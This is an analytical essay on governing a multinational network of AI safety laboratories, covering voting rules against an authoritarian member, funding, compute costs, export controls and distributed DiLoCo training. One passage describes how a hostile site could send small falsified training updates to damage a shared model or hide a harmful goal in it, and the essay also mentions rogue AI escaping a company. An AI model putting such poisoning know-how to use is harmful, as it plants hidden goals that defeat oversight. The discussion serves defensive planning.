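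Several parties could stop a project. A laboratory's director could halt work there, and the umbrella organisation could withdraw approval or compute. The host government could stop almost anything on its territory. The other members have no such power over a laboratory in another country, so they would have to rely on what they control, such as remote access to shared systems.

It is less clear who outside the network could stop a project. The umbrella organisation would have to coordinate with a global standards body, but this is a much weaker obligation than having to obey it. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that many overlapping institutions will govern AI, with none in authority over the others. This arrangement lets small groups of countries start quickly without a treaty. But it can leave gaps in oversight, and governments that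 dislike one institution can turn to another or create their own.

Bengio has since asked for stronger measures. Digital Watch's *UN urges global rules to ensure AI benefits humanity* reports that he called for greater oversight of AI in a Security Council debate. The United Nations' summary of the September 2025 meeting records a request for governments to exercise "substantial oversight and control". Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reported on an October open letter that called for such a regulator and for public disclosure of AI breaches. If governments created the regulator, it should be able to stop the network's projects too. An exemption for defensive research would be easy to abuse, because almost any developer could describe its work as defensive.

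### Independence from investors and governments

Bengio objects to both for-profit and government-run laboratories because their owners may sacrifice safety to other goals. Investors expect a company to increase its market share, which Bengio treats as a form of economic dominance. A for-profit laboratory that met this expectation would therefore break the rule against seeking dominance, which is one of the network's central rules. A government could break the same rule by using the research to dominate other countries.

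Bengio proposes that several governments negotiate the funding together, which should help when their aims conflict. Neither Canada nor Germany has a reason to pay for the other's industry to gain an advantage over its own, so both could accept a ban on such advantages. Joint negotiation helps much less when the members share an aim. All of them might like an advantage over China or American companies, and none would have a selfish reason to object.

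Non-profit status is also weaker protection than it looks. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and a counterweight to Google, as PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI* recounts. It could not raise the billions of dollars it needed to train its models, so it created a subsidiary that could pay investors a limited return. In 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and removed the limit, though the non-profit parent still exists. Public money could spare the network's laboratories from having to attract investors, but they would then depend on governments.

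Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, already faces this tension. At its launch in 2025, LawZero said its non-profit structure would insulate it from market and government pressures. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million. In LawZero's announcement (2026), Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment would help ensure that the next generation of AI was safe and "on Canadian terms". Canada's industry minister mentioned jobs, and Germany's digital minister mentioned technological sovereignty. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* includes both Solomon's remark and LawZero's earlier statement about government pressure.

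The promised money is worth about seven times the US$30 million that LawZero reportedly raised from its first donors (The Logic, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to researchers at AI companies, says that LawZero answers to no shareholders and has a plan to secure billions more. Few funders other than governments could provide that much without wanting shares in return. LawZero's announcement describes the same Scientist AI research as before, so the grant has not visibly changed LawZero's aims. Pressure to change them is more likely to come when the money runs out and LawZero has to ask for more.

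Working with national-security agencies creates further pressure, which a larger budget would not relieve. If the research is secret, the staff need security clearances, and a government can force out a director by withdrawing theirs. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission ended the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer's work as a government adviser by withdrawing his clearance, a few years after he had advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb.

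An agency could also ask a laboratory to keep quiet about a software flaw so that the agency's spies could use it. The US National Security Agency is widely believed to have kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for this reason. Hackers obtained the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry attack used it to lock computers in about 150 countries.

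The network could require its laboratories to report every flaw to the software's maker and to all members at the same time. It could also let the other members review any clearance decision that would remove a director. The agencies would probably dislike both rules and might share less of what they know about threats, so making the network more independent in this way could weaken its defensive work.

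### When the largest member turns authoritarian

Suppose five members contribute 40%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 10% of the budget. The largest contributor turns authoritarian, and the others want to stop sending it new research. The table shows what each voting rule would allow.

| Rule | Who could act against the largest member | Whose support it needs to pass its own proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Nobody | All four others |
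| Two-thirds, weighted by contribution | Nobody | The 25% member and one other, or the three smallest |
| Double majority: over half the money and at least three members | All four others together | Any two others |
| Double majority, with the accused member excluded | Any three of the four others | It has no vote |

Under unanimity, the largest member can veto everything. It can also do so under the two-thirds rule, because the other four members together have only 60% of the votes. Any member that contributes more than a third of the money has a veto under this rule.

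Under the double majority, the other four can act only if they all agree. If any one of them refuses, the remaining three contribute at most 50% of the money, and they need more than half. The authoritarian government therefore needs only one ally to protect itself, and it might find a country that contributes 10% fairly easy to bribe or threaten.

The European Union has had a similar problem. Its governments can suspend a member's voting rights for a serious and persistent breach of democratic values, but only after all the other members agree that the breach exists. The EU opened proceedings against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018. Each government promised to protect the other, and neither country lost its vote.

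Excluding the accused member from the vote would solve this problem if the rule counted only the other members' contributions. The other four provide 60% of the budget, so a majority would need more than 30%, and any three of them could act because even the smallest three provide 35%. However, three countries that provide 35% of the budget could then suspend the one that provides 40%, and a large country might refuse to join on those terms. One compromise would be to let any three members suspend another's access for 60 days, but to require all four of the others to expel it.

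Another weakness of the ordinary double majority is that the largest member can pass a proposal with the support of only the two smallest. If the largest member were an authoritarian government with two dependent allies, it could approve a weapons project over the objections of the other two members. Requiring the support of four members instead of three would prevent this without making it harder to act against the largest member, which already takes all four of the others.

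However, it would make acting against a smaller member harder. If the country that contributes 25% turned authoritarian, all the others would have to agree to act. Under the three-member rule, the largest member and any two others could act.

The double majority also fails if one member contributes half or more of the money, because the other members' contributions can never add up to more than half. The founders would have to cap that member's votes, much as Intelsat's permanent agreements capped the US share at 40%.

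The network needs different voting thresholds for different decisions. It could require unanimity to relax a limit in its charter, so that any member could block an attempt to weaken the mission. It could require a much smaller majority to suspend a member's access, because under a unanimity rule a single dissenting vote would let a hostile member keep its access.

### Withheld money and a seized laboratory

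If the authoritarian member, which contributes the most, stops paying after losing the vote, the other four have to increase their contributions by two-thirds to keep the budget the same. The country that paid 25% would then pay nearly 42%, a larger share than the authoritarian member had before. This would give it a veto under the two-thirds voting rule, so the network could again have a dominant member.

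A reserve would give the other members time to find the money or recruit a new member. If the network had saved a year's budget, the reserve could cover a 40% gap for two and a half years. Multi-year funding agreements would also help, but only for money the members have already paid. A government that has abandoned democracy may not honour a promise to pay next year, and in most countries a new parliament can cancel the promise. Members could instead pay several years' contributions in advance into an account abroad, where they could not take the money back.

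Losing the laboratory itself would be worse, because the other members could not recover the building or its systems by voting. Expelling the country from the network would only stop it from receiving new research. The other members would need to change any defensive methods that depended on secrecy and warn the organisations that used them.

If the laboratories share research, an authoritarian government that seizes the one in its country also gets the others' work. The network could reduce this loss by keeping some material only where it is needed, such as details of weaknesses in one country's power grid. But if it withheld methods for building advanced systems, the laboratories might no longer be able to back each other up.

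Access that expires automatically would help the members respond in time. Each laboratory's keys to the shared computers and files could stop working after a week unless the members renewed them. Under the double majority, the authoritarian government in the example needs one ally to stop the others from cutting off its access. If it needed a vote to renew its access, it would need two allies. Expiring keys would not protect anything it had already copied, and a long dispute could cut off a harmless laboratory during an attack. A short emergency extension for defensive work would reduce the risk of such a cutoff.

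### Holding the mission in place

A government could also change a laboratory's aims slowly, without seizing anything. It might ask for a small military project, appoint a sympathetic director, then make the next grant depend on more work of the same kind. A charter could forbid this, but if it only banned "military dominance", members could argue about what counts as dominance. More specific rules would be easier to enforce, such as a ban on developing offensive cyber tools and a ban on giving one member's armed forces a system before the other members can inspect it.

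An independent board could apply such rules, as long as the host did not choose its members. Staggered terms would also slow a takeover. Suppose a board has nine directors with six-year terms, and three seats come up every two years. A government that gained control of all new appointments would need between two and four years to replace a majority, compared with at most one year if all nine seats came up annually.

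LawZero offers a small example of such a board. In January 2026, it announced six directors, including Bengio, a former California Supreme Court judge and a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce (LawZero, 2026). None of their biographies lists a current government post. LawZero expects its board and advisory council both to safeguard its mission and to oversee its fundraising. These duties could conflict if a government offered a large grant with unsuitable conditions. A network could have one group raise the money and another decide whether the conditions were acceptable.

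A board with formal authority may still be unable to enforce its decisions. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned within five days, after nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. The board of a network laboratory would be stronger if the umbrella organisation could keep paying staff who followed the board's decisions, even after the host had cut off funds.

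Outside auditors could detect a slow change if they could compare a laboratory's declared projects with the records of what its chips had run. Suppose a secret military project has a 20% chance of being found in each monthly audit, independently of the others. The chance of finding it would be 74% within six months and 93% within a year. Those odds are good enough for catching slow changes, but monthly audits would not stop a government from copying the laboratory's files overnight. Auditors also need a way to report to all the members at once, because the host could suppress a report that only it received.

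If one member's government became authoritarian, copies held elsewhere would let the other members continue the work. The copies would have to include training software, data and experiment records as well as model weights, since somebody with only the weights can run a system but may not be able to improve it. If any three of five members could unlock the copies together, the authoritarian government could not open them alone, and the other four could open them even if one of them refused. The members should practise restoring the copies at another site, so that they can find anything missing before they lose the original. They would also need the researchers who know how to use the copies, and could agree in advance to give those researchers visas if they had to leave their country.

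### The aims of the 2023 essay and the Blueprint

These safeguards can preserve the network's mission only if the members agree on what it is. Two texts that list Bengio as an author suggest that agreement may be hard to reach. Under the 2023 essay's rules, the laboratories may work only on defence against rogue AI and may not use the technology for military or economic dominance. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published in November 2025, instead argues that joint development is essential to its members' sovereignty, democratic values, competitiveness and national security, and lists stronger military capabilities among the benefits.

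The *Blueprint* proposes that member states oversee the network but leave appointed leaders free to run its operations. The aim is to avoid the long search for consensus that has slowed some international projects. The *Blueprint* also warns against short-term funding and reliance on general-purpose agencies. It does not include a voting rule or specify who would appoint or dismiss the leaders.

Members could contribute money, computing equipment, data or staff. One option in the *Blueprint* is to give larger contributors more access to the resulting models. This would make it easier to persuade a large country to contribute, but in the five-member example it would also give the country that turned authoritarian more access than any other member.

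There is a good case that the two texts conflict. Bengio meant the 2023 ban on dominance to prevent an arms race, and the essay would have the laboratories share discoveries that have safe and beneficial uses so that all of humanity gained. The *Blueprint*, by contrast, makes national advantage the main reason to join, urges governments to act before the opportunity passes, and promises domestic companies a competitive edge through privileged access to the models. It also counts Meta's ban on most military uses of its Llama models as a reason not to depend on them.

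There is also a reasonable case that they do not conflict, because a country can become stronger without becoming dominant. The *Blueprint* says that its partnership "need not dominate the frontier" to be useful. Its members would mainly be trying to avoid dependence on the United States and China. In The Logic's *Bengio says Canada can't go it alone*, Bengio similarly argues that Canada has to join like-minded democracies in building and regulating AI or face domination by those two countries and their technology companies. The 2023 essay's proposal also depends on several democracies holding comparable AI power, so that the others could balance a member that turned authoritarian.

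The *Blueprint* also has aims that fit the essay: it makes responsible development a strategic goal, and it argues that members with different interests would find it harder to agree to withhold the technology from everyone else. Its partnership could also be a separate project, since Bengio could support one organisation that builds frontier models for its members and another, with different rules, that defends people against rogue AI. He is one of 29 authors and not the lead drafter, so the emphasis on competitiveness may not be mainly his.

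The second reading seems right about the general principles, but the first is more useful to whoever writes the charter. Suppose a member's air force asks for three tools: one that protects its own radar from hackers, one that disables a rival's radar, and one that helps its aircraft manufacturers take business from foreign competitors. Both texts would probably allow the first tool. The other two could count as military and economic benefits under the *Blueprint*, which has no equivalent of the 2023 ban on dominance to exclude them. Under the essay's rules, a laboratory would have strong grounds to refuse those two.

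The change of emphasis may reflect what persuades governments more than what Bengio wants. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) summarised the purpose of the *Blueprint*, which two of its staff co-wrote, as preserving the sovereignty, competitiveness and security of states. In February 2026, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* named LawZero's research as a possible area of cooperation within an effort to reduce dependence on foreign technology. When the two governments funded LawZero seven months later, Bengio said their support would improve both nations' technological sovereignty and help make AI safe.

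These aims can coexist while the same research serves both. They conflict if, for example, a safety test shows that a laboratory should delay a system that its funders want in order to catch up with a foreign company. A government that paid for sovereignty could then reasonably complain that it was not getting it. The founders could avoid some of these disputes by stating in the charter that safety takes priority and by giving the board, not the funders, the power to delay a system.

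They could also define dominance by asking whether the members would still want a tool if every other country had it. Software that protects hospitals from hackers passes this test, because a hospital is no less safe when foreign hospitals are protected as well. A tool for disabling a rival's radar fails, and so does privileged access for domestic companies, which would lose its value if everybody had it. The network could still keep a defensive method secret to stop attackers from studying it, but not to give members an advantage over other countries.

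## Computing power, money and researchers

A ban on dominance doesn't specify how powerful the network's own systems need to be. The network could cost tens of millions of dollars a year or billions, depending on the level chosen.

### How much the work needs

Much of the research needs very little compute. The largest model in LawZero's dropout experiment had 36 billion parameters. At 2 bytes each, they take up 72 GB, which fits on one high-end chip. Even an openly released model with a trillion parameters fits on one eight-chip server if engineers compress each parameter to 1 byte. Fifty researchers with one such server each would need 400 chips. If each chip costs $50,000, including its share of the server and the network, the total is $20 million. Most work on verified software, DNA screening and safety tests of open models falls in this range, and salaries would soon cost more than the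 machines.

A laboratory that searches for software flaws needs models about as good as the attackers' models, but it doesn't need to own them. At the average cost per task in DARPA's competition, 100,000 similar tasks would cost about $15 million. Paying for access is adequate against criminals who use the same commercial models, but not against a rogue AI that escapes from a company before the company releases it, because the laboratory would be defending with an older model.

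Building frontier models is far more expensive, but the network would have to do it if it wanted guardrails that match the most capable systems without relying on a company's permission. Members have a strong reason to share the cost, because if they train one model together they pay for training only once. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* points out that the cost of training a model, unlike the cost of running it, does not rise with the number of users.

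### What a frontier model costs

In November 2025, the *Blueprint* projected the following costs, in billions of dollars:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading compute cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

A cluster is a group of chips with links fast enough to train one model. The cost of a training run includes only a share of the cluster's price, based on how much of the cluster's working life the run takes. If a $3 billion cluster lasts four years, a six-month run costs $375 million plus electricity. But a network that wants its own cluster has to raise the whole $3 billion first.

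Each projection starts from a model made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The run cost for 2025 is the estimated $480 million for Grok 4, which includes hardware and electricity but not salaries. The *Blueprint* multiplies it by 2.4 each year, the rate at which the cost of the most compute-intensive models grew between 2016 and 2024. The cluster cost starts from the cost of the hardware for Grok 3 and is multiplied by 1.9 each year, a rate the *Blueprint* takes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 2019 to 2025.

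Small differences in these rates lead to large differences in cost after three years. If the cost of a run doubled each year, it would reach $3.8 billion in 2028, and if it tripled, $13 billion. The *Blueprint* repeats a warning from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, that the method behind the figures "lacks reliability or has significant limitations". It also lists higher forecasts from Anthropic's chief executive, who had expected runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, and from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who had expected clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028.

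The projection for clusters already looks too low. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* identifies Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, as the world's largest AI data centre, and in September 2026 Epoch AI put its capacity at about 946 megawatts. A data centre of that size generally costs tens of billions of dollars, several times the $5.7 billion projected for the year. The cost of the leading training run is harder to check because companies rarely publish it.

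Company spending has also grown faster than many governments can match. The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* puts major US technology companies' planned spending on data centres in 2026 at more than $600 billion, about twice what the *Blueprint* expected for 2025. LawZero's grant of up to C$300 million would not pay for one training run on the scale of Grok 4's.

### Who has the chips

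The *Blueprint* put the American share of global AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. The American and Chinese figures match Epoch AI's May 2025 data on clusters of GPUs, the most common type of AI chip. These data show where the clusters are but include only a small part of the world's chips. In the *Blueprint*'s chart for October 2025, the United States has the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of AI compute. China has 231,000, and the other G7 countries have 79,000 between them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100 equivalents, more than twelve times the sum of these three figures.

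Epoch AI has since made a broader estimate, based on customs records and data on domestic production, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The two estimates count different things, so China's share may not have fallen from 15%. The American share of new supply seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data, puts it at 60% to 63% a year for 2022 to 2024, 72% for 2025 and 78% for the first half of 2026.

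Smuggling makes the Chinese figures particularly uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total compute.

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A Microsoft data centre in Ireland counts as European by location but American by owner. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* adds that the users may be in a third place, since many systems are available remotely. Ownership matters for the network because, although a host government can seize a building, the owner can cut off a customer, and the US government can put pressure on an American owner. A European share of 5% by location therefore probably overstates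 how much compute Europeans control.

Epoch AI argues that the leading AI developers probably don't use most of the world's AI compute. This is encouraging for a coalition, because to reach the frontier its members would have to match one leading developer, which takes much less compute than matching the whole United States. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, so this advantage may not last.

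The members would also have to keep investing to maintain their share of the world's computing capacity. Stanford HAI reports that world capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, Europe has to more than triple its compute every year to keep its 5% share. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, projects that Europe's share will still be around 5% in 2031.

### Training one model in several countries

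If no member has enough chips in one place, several members could try to train a model together. In ordinary training, the chips combine their results after every step, so they need extremely fast links. A method called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) lets distant sites communicate much less often. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) describes how it works:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
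2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how much every parameter has changed.
4. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
5. They use the average to update the shared model, and each site starts again from the new version.

Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50. After 500 steps, it has reached 0.56 at a site in Canada and 0.52 at a site in Germany. The average change is 0.04, so in the simplest version both sites restart from 0.54.

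Exchanging results less often can save a lot of time. A model with 100 billion parameters at 16 bits takes up 200 GB, or 1,600 gigabits, so sending it over a link of 10 gigabits per second takes 160 seconds. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange results after every step, each step takes 170 seconds and training takes 17 times as long. If they exchange results every 500 steps, those steps take 5,160 seconds instead of 5,000, or about 3% longer.

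With the same link and step time, a model with a trillion parameters would need 1,600 seconds for each exchange, which would add 32% to the training time. Compressing the changes from 16 bits to 4 would reduce this to 8%, and the sites could also keep training while they send the changes. Members could also lay faster links, which would be cheap compared with the chips.

Researchers have tried the method on fairly large models. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports that a related method can train a model with 107 billion parameters over a network of 1 gigabit per second, and describes this as the largest model known to have been trained on such a decentralised cluster at the time. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) introduced a newer version that keeps training when some machines fail. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), researchers used this version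 to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. It needed 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary distributed training, and the model did as well on standard language benchmarks as one trained in a single data centre.

These models are much smaller than those at the frontier. Stanford HAI's comparison of Grok 4 with a 32-billion-parameter model implies that Grok 4 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, more than 25 times as many as the *DiLoCoX* model. The evidence on quality is also incomplete. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* notes that DiLoCo has matched ordinary training with up to eight copies of the model, but mainly when judged by how well the model predicts text. Researchers have paid much less attention to how well such models perform useful tasks after further training.

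Some evidence suggests that the method will work at larger scales. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites research in which the method became more effective as models grew, and sometimes did better than ordinary training. Other researchers are reducing the time sites spend waiting for each other. In *NoLoCo* (2025), sites exchange results in small groups instead of all at once. This made training steps twice as fast as with DiLoCo on links of 1 gigabit per second, and four times as fast on links of 100 megabits per second. The largest model in that experiment had 6.8 billion parameters.

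The network may benefit most from being able to continue training when a site drops out. If four equal sites train a model and one host government turns hostile, the other three can carry on with 75% of the compute, avoiding ITER's problem of irreplaceable parts. But the hostile government keeps the version of the model from the last exchange. Before leaving, it could also send false changes designed to damage the model or hide a harmful goal in it. If each update were a simple average of the four sites' changes, it would have a quarter of the influence. The others could reject changes that look very different from their own, but a careful saboteur would make small changes to avoid rejection.

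The method also does not help countries with only a few chips. In its basic form, every site has to store and train a complete copy of the model, so each needs a large cluster. The method could link three or four big data centres, but a university with 200 chips would contribute more by testing the finished model.

Sharing the work of running a finished model is much easier, because each site can answer users' questions without contacting the others. Data centres in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia all help to run Apertus, an open Swiss language model, as Taylor and Tan describe in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*. A network could use the same arrangement to keep its defences available if one site failed.

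### Dependence on American chips

The members will need chips that other countries control, whether they train models in one country or four. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia accounts for more than 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip. The *Blueprint* acknowledges that its plan assumes continued access to this hardware, much of which American companies sell.

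China could not replace these suppliers, even if the members were willing to buy from it. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, Huawei's output could be around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

If the network rented compute from an American company, an American cut-off could end its access within minutes. Chips it owned would keep running, so its existing defences would still work, but it could not replace the chips or add more. If the world's compute kept growing at the rate Stanford HAI reports, a coalition that started with 5% of it and bought nothing more would have 1.5% after a year and less than 0.5% after two. Members would therefore have some time to respond if they had bought their chips and kept them on their own territory.

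American export policy has changed several times in two years. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that the Trump administration decided not to enforce a broad export rule from January 2025, and in December approved sales of some advanced chips to China. Congress has been pushing for tighter controls. In 2026 a House committee passed bills that would require location tracking on exported chips and press allies to match US controls on chipmaking equipment.

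In November 2026 the US government tightened the rules on rented compute. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains that suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. They also need a licence to ship any advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Officials decide case by case and have not said which factors they will consider.

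The rule targets China but could also affect a network. If Singapore or Brazil joined, a laboratory there would need American permission to receive chips. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt from the country requirement if the exporter reports the shipments each month. An American cloud company could therefore bring chips into Singapore more easily than the network's laboratory could.

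Suppliers can also set conditions. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that Nvidia has told its data-centre customers not to let Chinese companies use more than 49% of their capacity. A network's members might not object to that condition, but they would have little power to refuse one they disliked.

Some potential members have influence over the AI supply chain, notably the Netherlands through its chipmaking machines, but such influence is easy to overestimate. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements and counts separately the positions that a country's companies hold and those on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one is in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of connection by itself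 gives a government control. Members that hope to deter a cut-off should therefore check which supplies they could legally withhold and how quickly the United States could replace them.

### Europe's planned gigafactories

The *Blueprint* counted on Europe having five "gigafactories" by 2027. These are very large AI data centres with at least 100,000 specialised chips each. The European Commission announced the plan in February 2025. Nearly two years later, nobody has started building one, according to Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*.

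The Commission did not open the bidding until 30 July 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that up to seven sites would share as much as €10 billion in EU and national money, which the Commission expects to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. The EU would contribute up to €500 million to each of four smaller projects and up to €1 billion to each of three larger ones, for a maximum of €5 billion. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that participating governments would match the EU's contribution.

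Little of this money is certain. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) put the committed amount at about €1 billion, the most the EU would pay for the first phase of all seven projects. Fakti reports that the other €4 billion depends on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments have yet to settle.

Three weeks before the 12 November deadline for applications to build AI gigafactories, the Commission had received none and had extended the deadline to 3 December, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports a further extension to 30 December for the larger projects. The smaller ones now have until 4 February 2027, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026).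 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told ECO that member states had asked for more time to arrange financing and contracts. She called the delay very regrettable but still expects projects to start within a year.

The plan initially attracted 77 proposals, so the reluctance probably has more to do with the terms than with the idea. Industry experts told Fakti's source that very few companies want to rent compute to train their own models. They estimated that training makes up about 30% of demand, but the gigafactories must reserve half their capacity for it. The public money covers only chips, so the companies must pay for buildings, staff and electricity.

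This mismatch could help a network, which would want the training capacity that companies don't. A long contract from several governments might also persuade a bank to lend to a bidder, and the rules allow a project to spread its sites across several countries. But the network would be one tenant among many in a building it didn't control. It would need its own secure area and a guarantee that the operator could not sell the network's capacity to a customer who offered more.

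The sites would also open late. Winners have up to 18 months to start operating after signing contracts, so a site contracted in mid-2027 might open at the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, if a site opened two years late with the same computing power, it would be about one-sixth as large relative to new supply. Newer chips would make up for part of the loss.

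If all the money arrives, the seven projects will cost an average of €4.3 billion each, or about $5 billion. That is close to the *Blueprint*'s projection for a leading cluster in 2026, but only a quarter of its projection for 2028. Concentrating the money on two sites would produce clusters closer to the frontier but leave most of the 18 participating countries without one, which may be politically impossible.

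### Whether the researchers would come

The *Blueprint* is more optimistic about recruiting researchers. It states that 87 of the world's 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. It suggests that governments could "call home" many of them by offering good salaries, enough compute and a project they believe in.

The count started with the 100 most-cited researchers who had the label "machine learning" on Google Scholar on 25 October 2025. Researchers qualified if they worked in or came from a country other than the United States or China, so someone who grew up in India and has worked in California for twenty years counts. The 13 who did not qualify come from the United States or China and work in one of the two.

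The figure shows that many leading researchers have ties elsewhere, but not how many would move. It also includes people from all other countries, even those that could not join a coalition of democracies. Citations favour people with long careers, while some engineers who know how to manage a very large training run work at companies that publish little. Counts by workplace are less hopeful. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, relays figures from *The Economist* in which the United States and China lead.

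Salaries alone should not prevent the network from hiring. Three hundred researchers at an average of $1 million a year would cost $300 million, less than the estimated cost of training Grok 4 once. Companies pay their most sought-after researchers far more than $1 million a year, and the network could not offer shares that might become valuable. But it could let people work on safety without leaving their country.

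Hiring would probably depend on compute as well, because a researcher who wants to study frontier systems has little reason to join a laboratory without it. Compute alone is not enough. According to the *Blueprint*, Meta had plenty of chips but struggled to reach the frontier, partly because it had too few leading researchers. The members would have to commit money to both compute and researchers at about the same time, before they knew whether either investment would succeed.

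### Whether a coalition could catch up

Many people doubt that such an investment would pay off. Keynes, in *Where is Europe's AI boom?*, notes that only one of the top 64 large language models is European. She cites an estimate that Europe could catch up by spending roughly €800 billion over three years, but treats the idea as unrealistic. The sum is more than twenty times the $37 billion that the *Blueprint*'s projections imply for building three leading clusters, one a year from 2026 to 2028. The lower figure leaves out buildings, electricity, staff and failed experiments. Neither figure is good enough to set a budget, but even the lower one is more than the whole gigafactory plan.

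China's experience suggests that a developer can stay close to the frontier with much less compute than the leaders. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, yet Tom's Hardware describes its open models as only months behind the American frontier. ChinaTalk estimates that clusters rented abroad provide a third of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models. A coalition without the United States might start with less compute than China, since the *Blueprint*'s chart gives the other G7 countries only about a third as much.

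One reply to Keynes is that the network has a narrower goal. It doesn't need to generate videos or serve hundreds of millions of users, and a smaller model can sometimes match a much larger one on particular tasks. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think, which performs comparably to Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. This reply is convincing for software verification or DNA screening, but less so for a guardrail that has to judge anything a frontier agent might do, because it needs broad knowledge as well as skill at one task.

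The *Blueprint* also expresses the hope that new methods will reduce the need for scale, and Scientist AI could be one of them. But a more efficient method helps everybody who learns it. If the network has one-twentieth of a company's compute and invents a method that is twenty times as efficient, it catches up, but it falls as far behind as before once the company learns the method. Secrecy could delay this, perhaps for long enough to matter during an attack. The network would benefit, however, if companies copied a method that made AI safer without making it more capable.

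Pooling would leave more money for such research. Taylor and Tan propose an international laboratory that trains basic models and gives them away, so that companies such as Mistral and Cohere don't each have to train their own. They estimate that participants could move up to 70% of what they spend on this initial training to specialised models and practical uses. However, their laboratory would publish its models, and a network could not safely publish a system that helps attackers.

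The quickest way to close the gap would be to negotiate access to company models. Governments could offer public contracts, or land and electricity for data centres, in return. A useful agreement would give the laboratories each new model some weeks before its release, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had the same tool. A stronger agreement would also place an encrypted copy of the weights in a member country, which the members could decrypt if the company or the US government cut off their access. Companies would resist storing weights abroad because of the risk of theft, and the US government might forbid it.

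Openly released models are a partial substitute, because nobody can switch off a copy that a laboratory has already downloaded. The *Blueprint* estimates that they trail closed models by about three months for some abilities and more than six months overall. It also expects national-security agencies to oppose the release of the most capable models, so the lag could grow.

Access would give the laboratories something to work with in months, whereas their own frontier programme would take years. They could use that time to find out whether Scientist AI works and whether several countries can train a large model together. But the *Blueprint* projects that a leading training run will cost nearly six times as much in 2028 as in 2026, so members that rely on access for too long may no longer be able to afford a frontier programme when they lose that access.

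## Who could join, and what members would share

The choice of member countries affects how much compute the network could pool and how much access to company models it could negotiate. Each new member is also another government that could leak the network's secrets or turn against the others. Bengio's 2023 essay proposes admitting democracies, while *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes a group of middle powers, without the United States or China. A wider network could also include rivals, such as China, in some of the work.

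### Three possible memberships

| | Democracies, including the United States | Middle powers | Wider circle that includes rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute on members' territory | At least 80% of the world's | At most 10% | Nearly all |
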